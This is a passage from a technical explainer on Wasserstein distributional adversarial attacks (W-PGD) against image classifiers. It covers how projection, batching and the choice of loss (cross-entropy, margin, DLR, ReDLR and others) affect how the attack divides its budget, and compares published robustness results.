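4. Project the dataset back into the Wasserstein ball (the set of datasets within distance δ of the original), and clip every pixel to its valid range.

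Bai and colleagues run 50 rounds, which takes between 1 and 12 hours on a single GPU. They set $\alpha = r\delta/I$, where $\delta$ is the radius, $I$ is the number of rounds and $r$ is a ratio that the evaluator chooses. With $r = 2$, $I = 50$ and $\delta = 8$, $\alpha$ is 0.32.

The choice of $r$ affects how much of the budget the attack uses. Before projection and clipping, each step moves the dataset by exactly $\alpha$, in the sense that the $p$-th powers of the displacements average $\alpha^p$. After $I$ steps, the total distance is therefore at most $r\delta$. If $r$ is 1 or less, the attack cannot leave the ball, but it will usually leave part of the budget unused because steps in different directions partly cancel. If $r$ is greater than 1, the attack can use the whole budget, and the result depends on the projection.

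With $p = \infty$ and the maximum norm, step 3 becomes the ordinary sign step, which is why Bai and colleagues describe PGD as a special case of their attack.

### How the projection can undo an error

Let $x_i$ be the original image and $x'_i$ the attacked one. The projection computes the current distance $D$ of the attacked dataset and shrinks every displacement by the same factor:

$$x'_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \frac{\delta}{D}\,(x'_i - x_i), \qquad D = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert^p\right)^{1/p}$$

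Suppose that $p = 2$, the ship's gradient norm is twice the cat's, and after some rounds the cat has moved 5.7 and the ship 9.7. The next step adds 0.2 and 0.4. The ship is now at 10.1, past its boundary at 10, so the classifier gets both photographs wrong. But the distance of the dataset is

$$D = \sqrt{(5.9^2 + 10.1^2)/2} \approx 8.27$$

which exceeds 8. The projection multiplies both displacements by 8/8.27, or 0.967. The cat ends at 5.7 and the ship at 9.8, where the classifier gets it right again. Shortening only the cat's displacement, from 5.9 to 5.0, would have satisfied the budget and kept both errors, because the cat needs just 2.

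The attack may still succeed on the ship. If the gradient norms stay in the same ratio and the directions stay constant, each round adds displacements in the proportion 1 to 2 and then scales both totals down by the same factor, so the totals drift towards that proportion. After about 30 more rounds, the ship's displacement rises above 10 and stays there. In general, an attack that converges satisfies the displacement formula with the gradients at the attacked images in place of those at the original images. Whether it converges before the last round depends on the number of rounds and the step size.

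A loss with no gradient on misclassified images prevents this recovery. Once the ship has crossed its boundary, step 3 adds nothing to its displacement, while step 4 keeps shrinking that displacement whenever other images push the dataset over the limit. With α = 0.32 and a radius of 8, the projection removes up to 3.8% per round. Eventually the classifier labels the ship correctly again, the gradient returns, and the ship crosses the boundary once more. Whether it ends up misclassified therefore depends partly on when the attack stops.

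Evaluators can limit the damage by recording accuracy after every projection and keeping the dataset with the lowest accuracy, since each projected dataset is a valid attack. If they combine misclassified inputs from different rounds, they need to recompute the total displacement, because it may exceed the budget.

The pseudocode of Bai and colleagues gives the factor as $\delta/D$, without capping it at 1. Read literally, this also enlarges displacements when the dataset is inside the ball, so the attack uses the full budget from the first round, except for what pixel clipping removes. A standard projection uses $\min(1, \delta/D)$, which leaves such a dataset unchanged. The two rules can produce different attacks, so anyone who runs the released code should check which one it applies. At $p = \infty$, the common factor also differs from ordinary PGD, which clips each number in each image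 separately. A common factor would shrink every image's displacement as soon as one exceeded the limit, so an evaluator has to use the usual clipping to reproduce PGD.

One experiment suggests how much W-PGD loses in practice. Bai and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and ran the CW attack, which searches for the smallest successful displacement of each image. The root mean square of these displacements was 0.000711, or about 0.18/255, so a budget with that radius at $p = 2$ is just enough to make the model misclassify all 1,000. With the same budget, 50 rounds of W-PGD with ReDLR succeeded on 934. The 66 failures could come from a poor division of the budget or from poor directions, and the experiment can't separate the two. The radius is also tiny, so the result is little evidence about attacks at 8/255, where the gradients change much more along the way. W-PGD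 took about 50 minutes and CW took 4.5 hours, though W-PGD ran on a newer GPU.

### Why the budget needs the whole dataset

A GPU usually can't process 10,000 photographs at once, so evaluators split the test set into batches. This is harmless for computing gradients but not for computing Υ or $D$. If each batch has its own Υ and projection, it also has its own budget, and the attacker can't move budget between batches.

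Suppose four photographs have distances to error of 2, 3, 10 and 11, with $p = 2$ and a radius of 8. Together they have a budget of 4 × 64 = 256, and reaching all four boundaries takes 4 + 9 + 100 + 121 = 234, so an ideal attack reduces accuracy to 0%. If the first two photographs form one batch and the last two another, each batch gets 128. The first batch needs only 13. The second needs 221 for both errors, so the attack can cause only one of them, and accuracy is 25% if the evaluator forbids splitting images.

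The batched attack is still valid, because a dataset whose batches all stay within δ is itself within δ. But it is weaker, so it makes the classifier look more robust than it is. In the extreme case of one image per batch, Υ equals that image's gradient norm, the displacement formula gives exactly δ, and the attack becomes pointwise for any $p$. Large random batches should weaken the attack much less, since each contains a similar mix of near and far images, but batches sorted by class or difficulty could weaken it a lot.

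Bai and colleagues mention mini-batches in their comparison with the CW attack, as a way to gain speed. An evaluator can keep that gain by computing the gradients in batches, storing them, and combining the norms before moving any image. Storage is not a serious obstacle. The gradients for the CIFAR-10 test set contain about 31 million numbers, or 123 megabytes at four bytes each. For 5,000 ImageNet photographs at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, they take about 3 gigabytes. (Training is a different matter, because the network changes after every batch.)

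The full projection uses a transport solver, a program that finds the closest overall matching between the original images and the attacked ones. Bai and colleagues leave the solver out of their experiments because of the computation it requires, and pair each image with its own attacked version instead. For the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images in each of 10 classes, a solver would have to compare every original with every attacked image of the same class. It would need to compute 10 million distances in every round before it could start matching.

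The simpler pairing still keeps the attack within its budget, and it is very likely to be the optimal matching anyway. If the attack moves no image by more than half the distance to the nearest other original of its class, then every attacked image is at least as close to its own original as to any other, so this pairing is optimal. Except for near-duplicates, different photographs are usually much further apart than this requires.

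A theorem in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) supports the same shortcut. If the attacker can only move each input to one new position, and the distance each input moves counts against the budget, the worst-case average loss changes only by an amount that shrinks faster than δ.

### Updating size and direction separately

In W-PGD, the gradient norm sets how fast an image moves and how fast the direction of its displacement can change. An image with a small gradient norm moves in small steps, so the attack hardly refines its direction even after many rounds. Under the maximum norm, displacing a pixel by −5 uses no more budget than displacing it by +5, but if the gradient reverses after the pixel has moved by +5, the attack still has to bring it back through zero to reach −5.

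He and colleagues propose a variant that avoids this coupling. Guangyi He is also one of the authors of W-PGD. The setting is deep hedging, in which a neural network decides how to trade so as to offset the risk of a financial contract such as an option. The inputs are simulated price paths instead of photographs, and the attack alters the paths to increase the hedging loss. The variant writes each attacked input as

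$$x'_i = x_i + b_i\,u_i$$

where $b_i \geq 0$ is the size of the displacement and $u_i$ is a direction whose entries lie between −1 and 1. He and colleagues call $b_i$ the budget of input $i$, although only its $p$-th power counts towards the shared total.

Each round computes one gradient with respect to the size and another with respect to the direction. The size grows by $\beta\,(g_i^b/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$, where β is the step size, $g_i^b$ is the slope of the loss as $b_i$ increases, and Υ now combines these slopes. The direction follows the sign of its gradient. The method then projects the dataset back into the ball as before. He and colleagues prove that a single step of the variant from the original data gives the same displacement as W-PGD, so any difference comes from later rounds.

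Two formulas in their paper look like misprints, and an evaluator who copies them would get a different attack. The projection factor appears as $\max(1, \delta/D)$, which would never shrink a dataset that exceeds the limit. In the algorithm for the variant, Υ has the exponent $1/p$, while the accompanying lemma has $1/q$. The two exponents are equal only at $p = 2$.

He and colleagues compared the methods on a hedging network with an average loss of 1.928 before the attack. These are the losses when the attack alters the prices only:

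| Radius | W-PGD | Separate size and direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.964 | 1.964 |
| 0.1 | 2.437 | 2.447 |
| 0.3 | 4.515 | 4.577 |
| 0.5 | 7.541 | 8.075 |

The methods tie at the smallest radius, as the theory predicts. At a radius of 0.1 the variant adds about 2% more loss than W-PGD, and at 0.5 about 10% more. A second version of the attack, which also alters price volatility, has a smaller advantage of about 5% at 0.5.

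These results make the variant worth trying on image classifiers, but they don't show that it would cause more errors there. In hedging, the attacker wants to raise the average loss itself, whereas in classification the average loss is only a proxy for the number of errors. A method that raises it further may just push misclassified images deeper into the wrong class. The variant still sets the size of each displacement from the slope of the loss, so if the loss is badly chosen, it will also allocate budget to the wrong inputs.

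## Choosing between cross-entropy and margin losses

W-PGD scales each image's displacement by the gradient norm of its loss, so the choice of loss partly determines which images move. For example, with two classes, the common losses depend only on the margin $m$, so their gradients equal the gradient of the margin loss multiplied by a factor that depends on $m$. This factor determines how much of the budget each image receives.

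Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten images correctly, each with a margin of +3, and misclassifies the other two, each with a margin of −3. The margin is equally sensitive to pixel changes on all ten. With order $p = 2$ and a radius of 8 in units of 1/255, the squared displacements can total at most 10 × 8² = 640. The two misclassified images need none of this total because they are already wrong.

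### Cross-entropy

For any number of classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i = (1 - p_y) \sum_{i \neq y} \frac{p_i}{1 - p_y}\, \nabla (z_i - z_y)$$

The fractions in the second form add up to 1, so the sum is an average over the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 3, 1 and seven zeros, "dog" has 67% of the weight, "frog" has 9%, and the other seven classes share 23%. The factor $1 - p_y$, which scales this average, is close to 0 when the classifier is confidently right and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong.

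In the ten-image example, the factor is 0.047 for the correct images and 0.953 for the errors. The displacement formula then moves each correct image by 0.9 and each error by 17.8. The two errors receive 99% of the squared budget, although the classifier already gets them wrong.

Recomputing the gradients does not help much. Suppose each unit of movement changes the margin by 0.35, so a correct image must move 8.6 units to be misclassified. Moving the two errors makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answers, which keeps their factor near 1. Over repeated steps, the movement settles at about 1.3 units for each correct image and 17.7 for each error, so accuracy stays at 80%.

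Cross-entropy also divides the budget badly when every image starts out correctly classified. If the cat has a margin of 1, the ship has a margin of 5, and both margins fall by 0.5 per unit of perturbation, then reducing them to zero takes 2 units for the cat and 10 for the ship. At a radius of 8, the formula moves the cat by 11.3 units and the ship by only 0.3, so the ship stays correctly classified.

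In a pointwise attack, the size of the gradient matters only through rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, and the coefficient of $\nabla z_y$ becomes zero. Croce and Hein show this problem on a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues, for which nearly every gradient entry vanishes. The classifier's adversarial accuracy is 79.67% under cross-entropy with APGD, their version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, but 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by a constant does not change any prediction but makes PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

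Classifiers without any defence can also have zero gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in models that classify ballot images, and used a margin loss to get round them. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes an attack at a radius of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace an image with any other. APGD with cross-entropy still failed to bring one model to 0% accuracy, even after extensive tuning.

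Cross-entropy has an advantage against classifiers with a random component, whose prediction for the same image can change from one run to the next. Pushing an image deeper into the wrong class makes the error more likely to recur. In each of nine tests of such classifiers, Croce and Hein's attack reduced accuracy more with cross-entropy than with their own loss.

### How maximising cross-entropy can miss an error

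Cross-entropy has another weakness besides rounding. Robey and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the zero-one loss. Lowering this bound in training therefore limits the error. An attacker raises the bound instead, but it can be high even when the model makes no error.

Besides the ten-class counterexample described earlier, they give a linear one that shows which way the attack moves the input. An input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the three classes have logits $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The original input, (0, −1), belongs to the first class, and its logits are 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

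| Loss maximised | Attacked input | Logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.20) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | right |
| Margin | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | wrong |

The cross-entropy attack fails because its gradient averages over the other classes. Moving right raises the third class's score and lowers the second's, and moving left does the opposite. The two classes have equal weight, so the horizontal components cancel and the gradient points straight up. An attack on the margin targets one of the two classes and moves diagonally towards it.

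When inputs share a budget, a poor direction wastes some of it even if the attack eventually succeeds. The cross-entropy route goes straight up and reaches a tie after a distance of 1, whereas the nearest error is 0.71 away. At $p = 2$, budget use grows with the square of the distance, so the cross-entropy route uses twice as much for the same error.

Robey and colleagues' remedy is BETA (Best Targeted Attack), which maximises $z_j - z_y$ separately for each incorrect class $j$ and keeps the best result. On nine CIFAR-10 classifiers, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack and ran about five times faster. The computation grows with the number of classes, from 9 separate searches on CIFAR-10 to 999 on ImageNet.

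### The raw logit margin

Attack papers often call the margin loss the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who used it in 2017. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{margin}} = \nabla z_{\max} - \nabla z_y$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit among the rival classes. The formula is the same for correct and wrong inputs, and no factor shrinks it when the classifier is confident.

All ten images in the example therefore move by 8 units. The two that were already misclassified use 128 of the 640 units of squared budget, so 20% is wasted, compared with 99% under cross-entropy. Even this smaller waste can change the result. The eight correctly classified images each need to move 8.6 units, so the attack causes no new errors. An attack that left the two errors alone could move the other eight by 8.9 units each, enough to make the classifier get them all wrong. The numbers were chosen to make the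 waste matter. If the correctly classified images needed only 7 units, the raw margin loss would cause all eight to be misclassified despite the waste.

Assuming equal margin gradients is also a simplification. On a real network, the margin falls faster on some images than on others, and an attack using the raw margin allocates more of the budget to those images. If two correctly classified images have the same margin, the one whose margin falls faster is closer to an error and needs less movement, so the attack tends to move it further than necessary.

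In pointwise attacks, the raw margin avoids the worst failures of cross-entropy because its gradient contains no probabilities that can round to 0 or 1. The margin still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient. Such rescaling does not change how W-PGD divides the budget.

### Variants between cross-entropy and the margin

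An evaluator can also keep cross-entropy and scale down the logits. Dividing all logits by 10 reduces the margins in the example to ±0.3, which brings the factors much closer together, at 0.43 for correct images and 0.57 for errors. The correct images now move by 7.4 and the errors by 10.0, so the errors' share of the squared budget falls from 99% to 31%. With larger divisors, their share approaches 20%, as with the raw margin.

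With more than two classes, dividing the logits helps the attack allocate its budget but makes it aim less directly at the nearest wrong class. The probabilities become more equal, so the gradient averages over more wrong classes. For the cat photograph, dividing by 10 cuts the weight of "dog" from 67% to 14%, while the seven classes with a logit of zero together have 74%.

The MIFPE loss (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors") divides each image's logits by the gap between the two largest. The attack treats this gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse this loss and propose T-MIFPE, a version that recalculates the best scale before each step to reduce rounding errors.

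That solves a pointwise problem but can create a distributional one. In the example, the scaled margins are ±1, and the two misclassified images receive 65% of the squared budget. The gradient also grows without limit near the boundary, because the attack divides by a gap that approaches zero. A correctly classified image with a margin of 0.03 has 100 times the gradient norm of one with a margin of 3, and at $p = 2$ it receives 10,000 times as much squared budget. With 10,000 test images and W-PGD's step size of 0.32, one such image could move by up to 32 units in one round.

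Another option is to use the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which gives the loss $1 - p_y$. With two classes, the margin's gradient is then scaled by $p_y(1 - p_y)$. This factor is 0.045 at margins of both +3 and −3, so all ten images move equally. It is largest at the decision boundary and falls off on both sides, so less of the budget goes to confident errors, but also less to correct images far from the boundary. In the cat and ship example, the cat's gradient is still 30 times the ship's.

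*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng et al., 2024) proposes the probability margin, $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability among the rival classes. With two classes, it equals $2(1 - p_y) - 1$, so it divides the budget exactly as $1 - p_y$ does. With more classes, it concentrates the upward push on the rival logits more heavily on the leading rival than cross-entropy does. For the cat, "dog" receives 88% of that push instead of 67%.

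Xie and colleagues also show how these losses relate to targeted cross-entropy, which they write as $\log p_{\max}$. The attack increases the probability of the strongest rival instead of lowering that of the true class. Adding the two kinds of cross-entropy gives the raw margin:

$$-\log p_y + \log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - z_y$$

The gradient of the probability margin is a weighted sum of the same two gradients, with weight $p_y$ on ordinary cross-entropy and $p_{\max}$ on the targeted form.

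With two classes, targeted cross-entropy has the factor $p_y$, which reverses the pattern of ordinary cross-entropy. The factor is near 1 for images the model classifies correctly with high confidence and near 0 for images it misclassifies with high confidence. The following table compares the losses in the ten-image example.

| Loss | Factor at +3 | Factor at −3 | Each correct image moves | Each error moves | Errors' share of squared budget |
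|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.9 | 17.8 | 99% |
| MIFPE | 0.090 | 0.244 | 5.3 | 14.4 | 65% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 10 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 31% |
| Raw margin | 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 20% |
| $1 - p_y$ | 0.045 | 0.045 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 20% |
| Probability margin | 0.090 | 0.090 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 20% |
| Targeted cross-entropy | 0.953 | 0.047 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 0.06% |

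Targeted cross-entropy also does well on the cat and the ship. It first splits the perturbation budget so that the cat moves by 6.7 and the ship by 9.1. The cat's gradient shrinks once it has crossed its boundary, and with repeated steps the distances settle at 4.7 for the cat and 10.3 for the ship, which is enough to misclassify both. The raw margin loss keeps moving each image by 8, so the ship never reaches its boundary at 10.

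This makes targeted cross-entropy look like a promising choice at finite $p$, but the calculation covers only two classes and margins that change at a constant rate. Bai and colleagues compare cross-entropy, DLR and ReDLR, so their experiments don't test targeted cross-entropy. With more classes, a low-confidence error keeps a sizeable gradient, because $p_{\max}$ can be far below 1 even when the prediction is wrong. Maximising $p_{\max}$ can also miss errors. It ranks a correctly classified point, where the true class has a probability of 0.50 and the strongest rival 0.45, above a misclassified point where they have 0.30 and 0.40. The probability margin avoids this problem because it is positive only for errors.

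### The Difference of Logits Ratio

A classifier's prediction stays the same if someone adds a constant to all its logits or multiplies them by a positive number. Cross-entropy is unaffected by the addition but not by the multiplication, and so is the raw margin. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that neither operation changes. They divided the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

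$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies numerator and denominator alike, so the ratio stays the same. Dividing by a single logit would have the same effect, but adding a constant would then change the loss, so the denominator has to be a difference.

If the classifier is right, $z_y$ is the largest logit and the loss is

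$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The second logit is at least as large as the third, so the numerator can't exceed the denominator and the loss lies between −1 and 0. It equals −1 when the second and third logits are equal and nears 0 as the second logit approaches the first.

When the model misclassifies an input, the range of the loss depends on the rank of the true class. If the true class ranks second, the loss lies between 0 and 1. If it ranks third, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. If it ranks fourth or lower, the loss has no upper limit. For example, with logits of 3, 2.9 and 2.9 for three wrong classes and 0 for the true class, the loss is 3/0.1 = 30.

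The gradient on a correct input is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{1}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} \left[ \frac{z_{(2)} - z_{(3)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} \nabla\left(z_{(2)} - z_{(1)}\right) + \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} \nabla\left(z_{(2)} - z_{(3)}\right) \right]$$

The expression in brackets is a weighted average of two terms, one that brings the second logit closer to the first and one that moves the second logit away from the third. The factor in front of the brackets shrinks as the gap between the first and third logits grows, so images that the model classifies confidently have smaller gradients.

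Compare a correct image with logits 10, 2 and 0 and another with logits 3, 2 and 0. Suppose each logit depends on its own group of pixels, all logits have the same gradient norm, and the margin can fall by 1 per unit of movement in the maximum norm. The images then need 8 units and 1 unit to become errors. At $p = 2$ and a radius of 8, the displacement formula gives:

| Loss | Gradient norm, logits 10, 2, 0 | Gradient norm, logits 3, 2, 0 | First image moves | Second image moves |
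|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0004 | 0.295 | 0.01 | 11.3 |
| DLR | 0.1 | 0.333 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| Raw margin | 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Movement needed | | | 8 | 1 |

DLR disadvantages the confident image less than cross-entropy does, but it still gives 92% of the squared budget to the image that needs only one unit. The raw margin moves both images just far enough.

In the eight-and-two example, DLR needs a third class. If that class has a logit of −1 on every image and the other two logits are 3 and 0, the gap between the largest and third-largest logits is 4 for both correctly classified and misclassified images. Under the same assumptions about the pixels, all ten gradient norms are equal, so the attack again wastes 20% of the budget on the two misclassified images.

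The waste can be much worse with four or more classes. For a misclassified image with logits 3, 2.9, 2.9 and 0, the gradient norm under the same assumptions is 300, about 900 times that of the correctly classified image with logits 3, 2 and 0. One such image could use up nearly the whole budget of a small test set. Increasing the loss also brings the top three logits closer together, which makes the gradient even larger. A pointwise sign step avoids this problem because it moves each image by no more than its own radius.

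DLR is undefined for two classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit. The two papers on election systems drop the denominator, which leaves the raw margin. This removes the protection against rescaling of the logits, though *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that the simplified loss worked as expected.

For attacks on a chosen rival class $t$, Croce and Hein use a modified version:

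$$L_{\text{targeted DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)/2}$$

With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever $t$ ranked third on a correctly classified input, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. Targeting nine rival classes one at a time lowered accuracy more than the untargeted loss did in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 percentage points. A loss can therefore appear to fail because the attack tried too few rival classes.

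### What pointwise comparisons measure

Croce and Hein compared the three main losses on 43 classifiers trained to resist changes bounded in the maximum norm. Under APGD attacks, the classifiers' average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the raw margin and 48.53% with DLR. On individual classifiers, the raw margin was up to 21 points worse for the attacker than DLR and at most 5 points better.

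Yu and colleagues found a different order when they ran PGD for 100 steps on 30 classifiers. The raw margin reached a lower accuracy than DLR on every one. Cross-entropy beat the raw margin on 12 of the 30, but by less than one percentage point each time. Four of their CIFAR-10 results show how much the comparison varies with the classifier (the names refer to training methods, and all figures are adversarial accuracies in percent at 8/255):

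| Classifier | Cross-entropy | Raw margin | DLR | MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovering limits, largest network | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 39.77 |
| YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 39.76 |

Gradients vanish on the neural level sets classifier by Atzmon and colleagues. With MMA training, all four losses leave accuracy more than 7 points above AutoAttack's figure, which suggests that a better loss is not always enough. The disagreement with Croce and Hein about DLR may come from the choice of classifiers, because theirs included many defences that hid gradients and that AutoAttack later broke.

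MIFPE did better than cross-entropy on 29 of the 30 classifiers. Yu and colleagues claim all 30, but their table gives one MNIST classifier an accuracy of 93.08% under MIFPE and 93.06% under cross-entropy. Recalculating the scale at each step, as T-MIFPE does, changed the accuracy by less than 0.2 points in every case.

Xie and colleagues tested 29 of the most robust classifiers on RobustBench. With ordinary PGD, the probability margin beat cross-entropy, DLR and the raw margin on all of them. On the 11 ImageNet classifiers, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.22 points more than the best of the other three losses. Cross-entropy beat DLR on 8 of these 11 but on none of the 18 CIFAR classifiers, so the ranking of losses can change between datasets.

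In their experiments with ordinary PGD, MIFPE beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 classifiers. Much of the success of their full method, the Probability Margin Attack, therefore comes from its two stages. It uses only one of the two probabilities for the first quarter of its steps, then switches to their difference. The full attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every classifier and took about 3% as long.

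These rankings may not hold for finite $p$. With two classes, every loss in the ten-image table gives PGD the same gradient signs, so under the maximum norm the losses can differ in a pointwise comparison only through rounding errors. Yet the share of the squared budget that goes to images that are already misclassified ranges from 0.06% to 99% across these losses. With more classes, a pointwise comparison also measures how good each loss's attack direction is, but it still doesn't measure how the budget is divided among images.

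The case for caution is clearest with MIFPE, which is among the strongest losses in both recent comparisons but gives existing errors more of the budget than the raw margin does and has huge gradients near the boundary. Only an experiment at finite $p$ can settle whether it would do worse in W-PGD. Bai and colleagues ran such experiments with cross-entropy and DLR, which work well together in pointwise attacks, and found that both did worse than ReDLR, which gives misclassified images no gradient.

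## Leaving misclassified examples out of the loss

To stop W-PGD from spending budget on images that the classifier already gets wrong, Bai and colleagues remove the gradient on those images with a small change to DLR. They call the result the rectified DLR loss, or ReDLR:

$$L_{\text{ReDLR}} = \min(L_{\text{DLR}},\, 0) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{z_y - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} & \text{if } z_y = z_{(1)} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

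ReDLR has the same value and gradient as DLR on correctly classified images, and its value and gradient are zero on misclassified ones. DLR reaches 0 at the decision boundary, so ReDLR is continuous there but has a kink. ReDLR always lies between −1 and 0, which removes the extreme values that DLR can take on errors.

An evaluator can rectify other losses too. The rectified margin loss is $\min(L_{\text{margin}}, 0)$. Cross-entropy is harder to rectify because it has no single value at the decision boundary. Le and colleagues calculate that, with ten classes, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of almost log 10 = 2.30, and an error can have one as low as log 2 = 0.69. A cap at 0.69 would remove the gradient from many correctly classified images, and a cap at 2.30 would keep it for many misclassified ones. So the attack has to check each prediction and set the gradient to zero wherever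 the prediction is wrong. This works for any loss, but rectified cross-entropy jumps at the boundary, so the small-radius theorem behind W-PGD does not apply to it.

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack already had a flat region of this kind. It minimises the size of the displacement plus a penalty based on the logits, and a hinge holds the penalty constant once the attack has succeeded by a chosen amount. Only the displacement term then has a gradient, so the attack pulls the image back towards the original until the penalty has a gradient again. W-PGD has no term that shortens one image's displacement, so with ReDLR an image that crosses the boundary stops there unless the projection shrinks the whole dataset's displacements.

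### Old errors and new errors

In W-PGD, an image with no gradient takes no step and adds nothing to Υ, so the other images take larger steps. Suppose that a share $e$ of the images is wrong before the attack and that the correct images all have the same gradient norm. The displacement formula then moves each correct image by

$$\delta\,(1 - e)^{-1/p}$$

In the example of eight correctly classified images with margin +3 and two misclassified images with margin −3, a rectified margin loss leaves the misclassified images unchanged and moves each correct image by 8.9/255, which is enough to reduce accuracy from 80% to 0%.

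If 10% of the images are misclassified at the start, the same formula gives 8.4 units, only 5% more than the radius. Rectification therefore helps little when misclassified and correctly classified images have similar gradients. It helps much more with a loss like cross-entropy, which put 99% of the squared budget on the two misclassified images.

Under a rectified loss, an image that was misclassified from the start uses none of the budget, because the attack never moves it. But if the attack pushes the ship over the boundary at a distance of 10 and $p = 2$, the ship uses 100 units of squared budget, which still count in every later round. Rectification stops the attack from using more budget on the ship, but the attack could recover the 100 units only by moving the ship back, which would undo the misclassification.

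The projection can also undo a new error by pulling it back across the boundary, as it did with the ship, but an old error is permanent because its displacement is zero and stays at zero. An evaluator can therefore skip the gradient computation for old errors throughout the attack, but has to check the new ones again after every projection.

Misclassified examples left out of the loss must stay in the dataset. They still count towards $N$, so the attacker can use their share of the budget on the correctly classified examples. In the eight-and-two example, deleting the two errors cuts the total squared budget from 640 to 512. Each correct image then moves by only 8 units, as under the raw margin, and the attack causes no new errors. The code also needs to stop once no correct image is left, because the step formula divides by Υ, which is then zero.

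The loss has to compare the prediction with the true label. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) train classifiers against W-PGD, updating the network with cross-entropy because ReDLR is flat on errors. They explain that ReDLR lets the attacker save budget for images that need attacking, but their formula for the attack applies ReDLR to the network's outputs on the original and attacked images, without the label. Read literally, the formula treats the network's original prediction as correct, so no image would start out as an error and the attack would use budget to change answers that were already wrong.

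The same paper suggests how to divide the budget when the whole dataset is too large to process together. A batch with many errors has fewer images that can use the budget, so it should receive less. At $p = 2$, Bai and colleagues give each batch the radius

$$\delta_B = \delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon}$$

where $\Upsilon_B$ combines the gradient norms in that batch. With ReDLR, a batch that the classifier gets entirely wrong receives nothing. They tested this version on five networks. Its accuracy was between 0.03 and 7.3 percentage points higher than under ordinary W-PGD, so it is a weaker attack, but between 6.6 and 13.9 points lower than under the pointwise attack.

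### Why a pointwise attack gains only time

In a pointwise attack, an evaluator can also stop attacking an image once the classifier gets it wrong. If 15% of a test set of 10,000 images is misclassified at the start, a 50-step attack can skip 75,000 of its 500,000 gradient computations. This does not let the attack move the other images any further, because the limit of δ applies to each image separately.

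Rectification can't uncover more errors in a pointwise attack that already keeps every misclassified image it finds. Comparing DLR and ReDLR pointwise would therefore reveal almost nothing about how they differ at finite $p$.

### The comparison on RobustBench networks

Bai and colleagues compared cross-entropy, DLR and ReDLR on leading RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10. They ran 50 steps of W-PGD at $p = 2$ with each loss and averaged adversarial accuracy over the networks. Pointwise AutoAttack results at the same radii serve as a reference.

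| Norm and radius | AutoAttack, p = ∞ | Cross-entropy, p = 2 | DLR, p = 2 | ReDLR, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean norm, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

RobustBench has separate lists of networks for the two norms, so the rows should not be compared with each other.

A distributional attacker may use any pointwise attack of the same radius, so the true average at $p = 2$ in the maximum norm can't be above 57.66%. Cross-entropy overstates it by at least 3.7 points and DLR by at least 21.3. Most of these networks classify between 80% and 92% of the clean images correctly, so W-PGD with DLR achieved very little. An evaluator who relied on it would conclude that the networks resist the stronger, distributional attacker better than the pointwise one.

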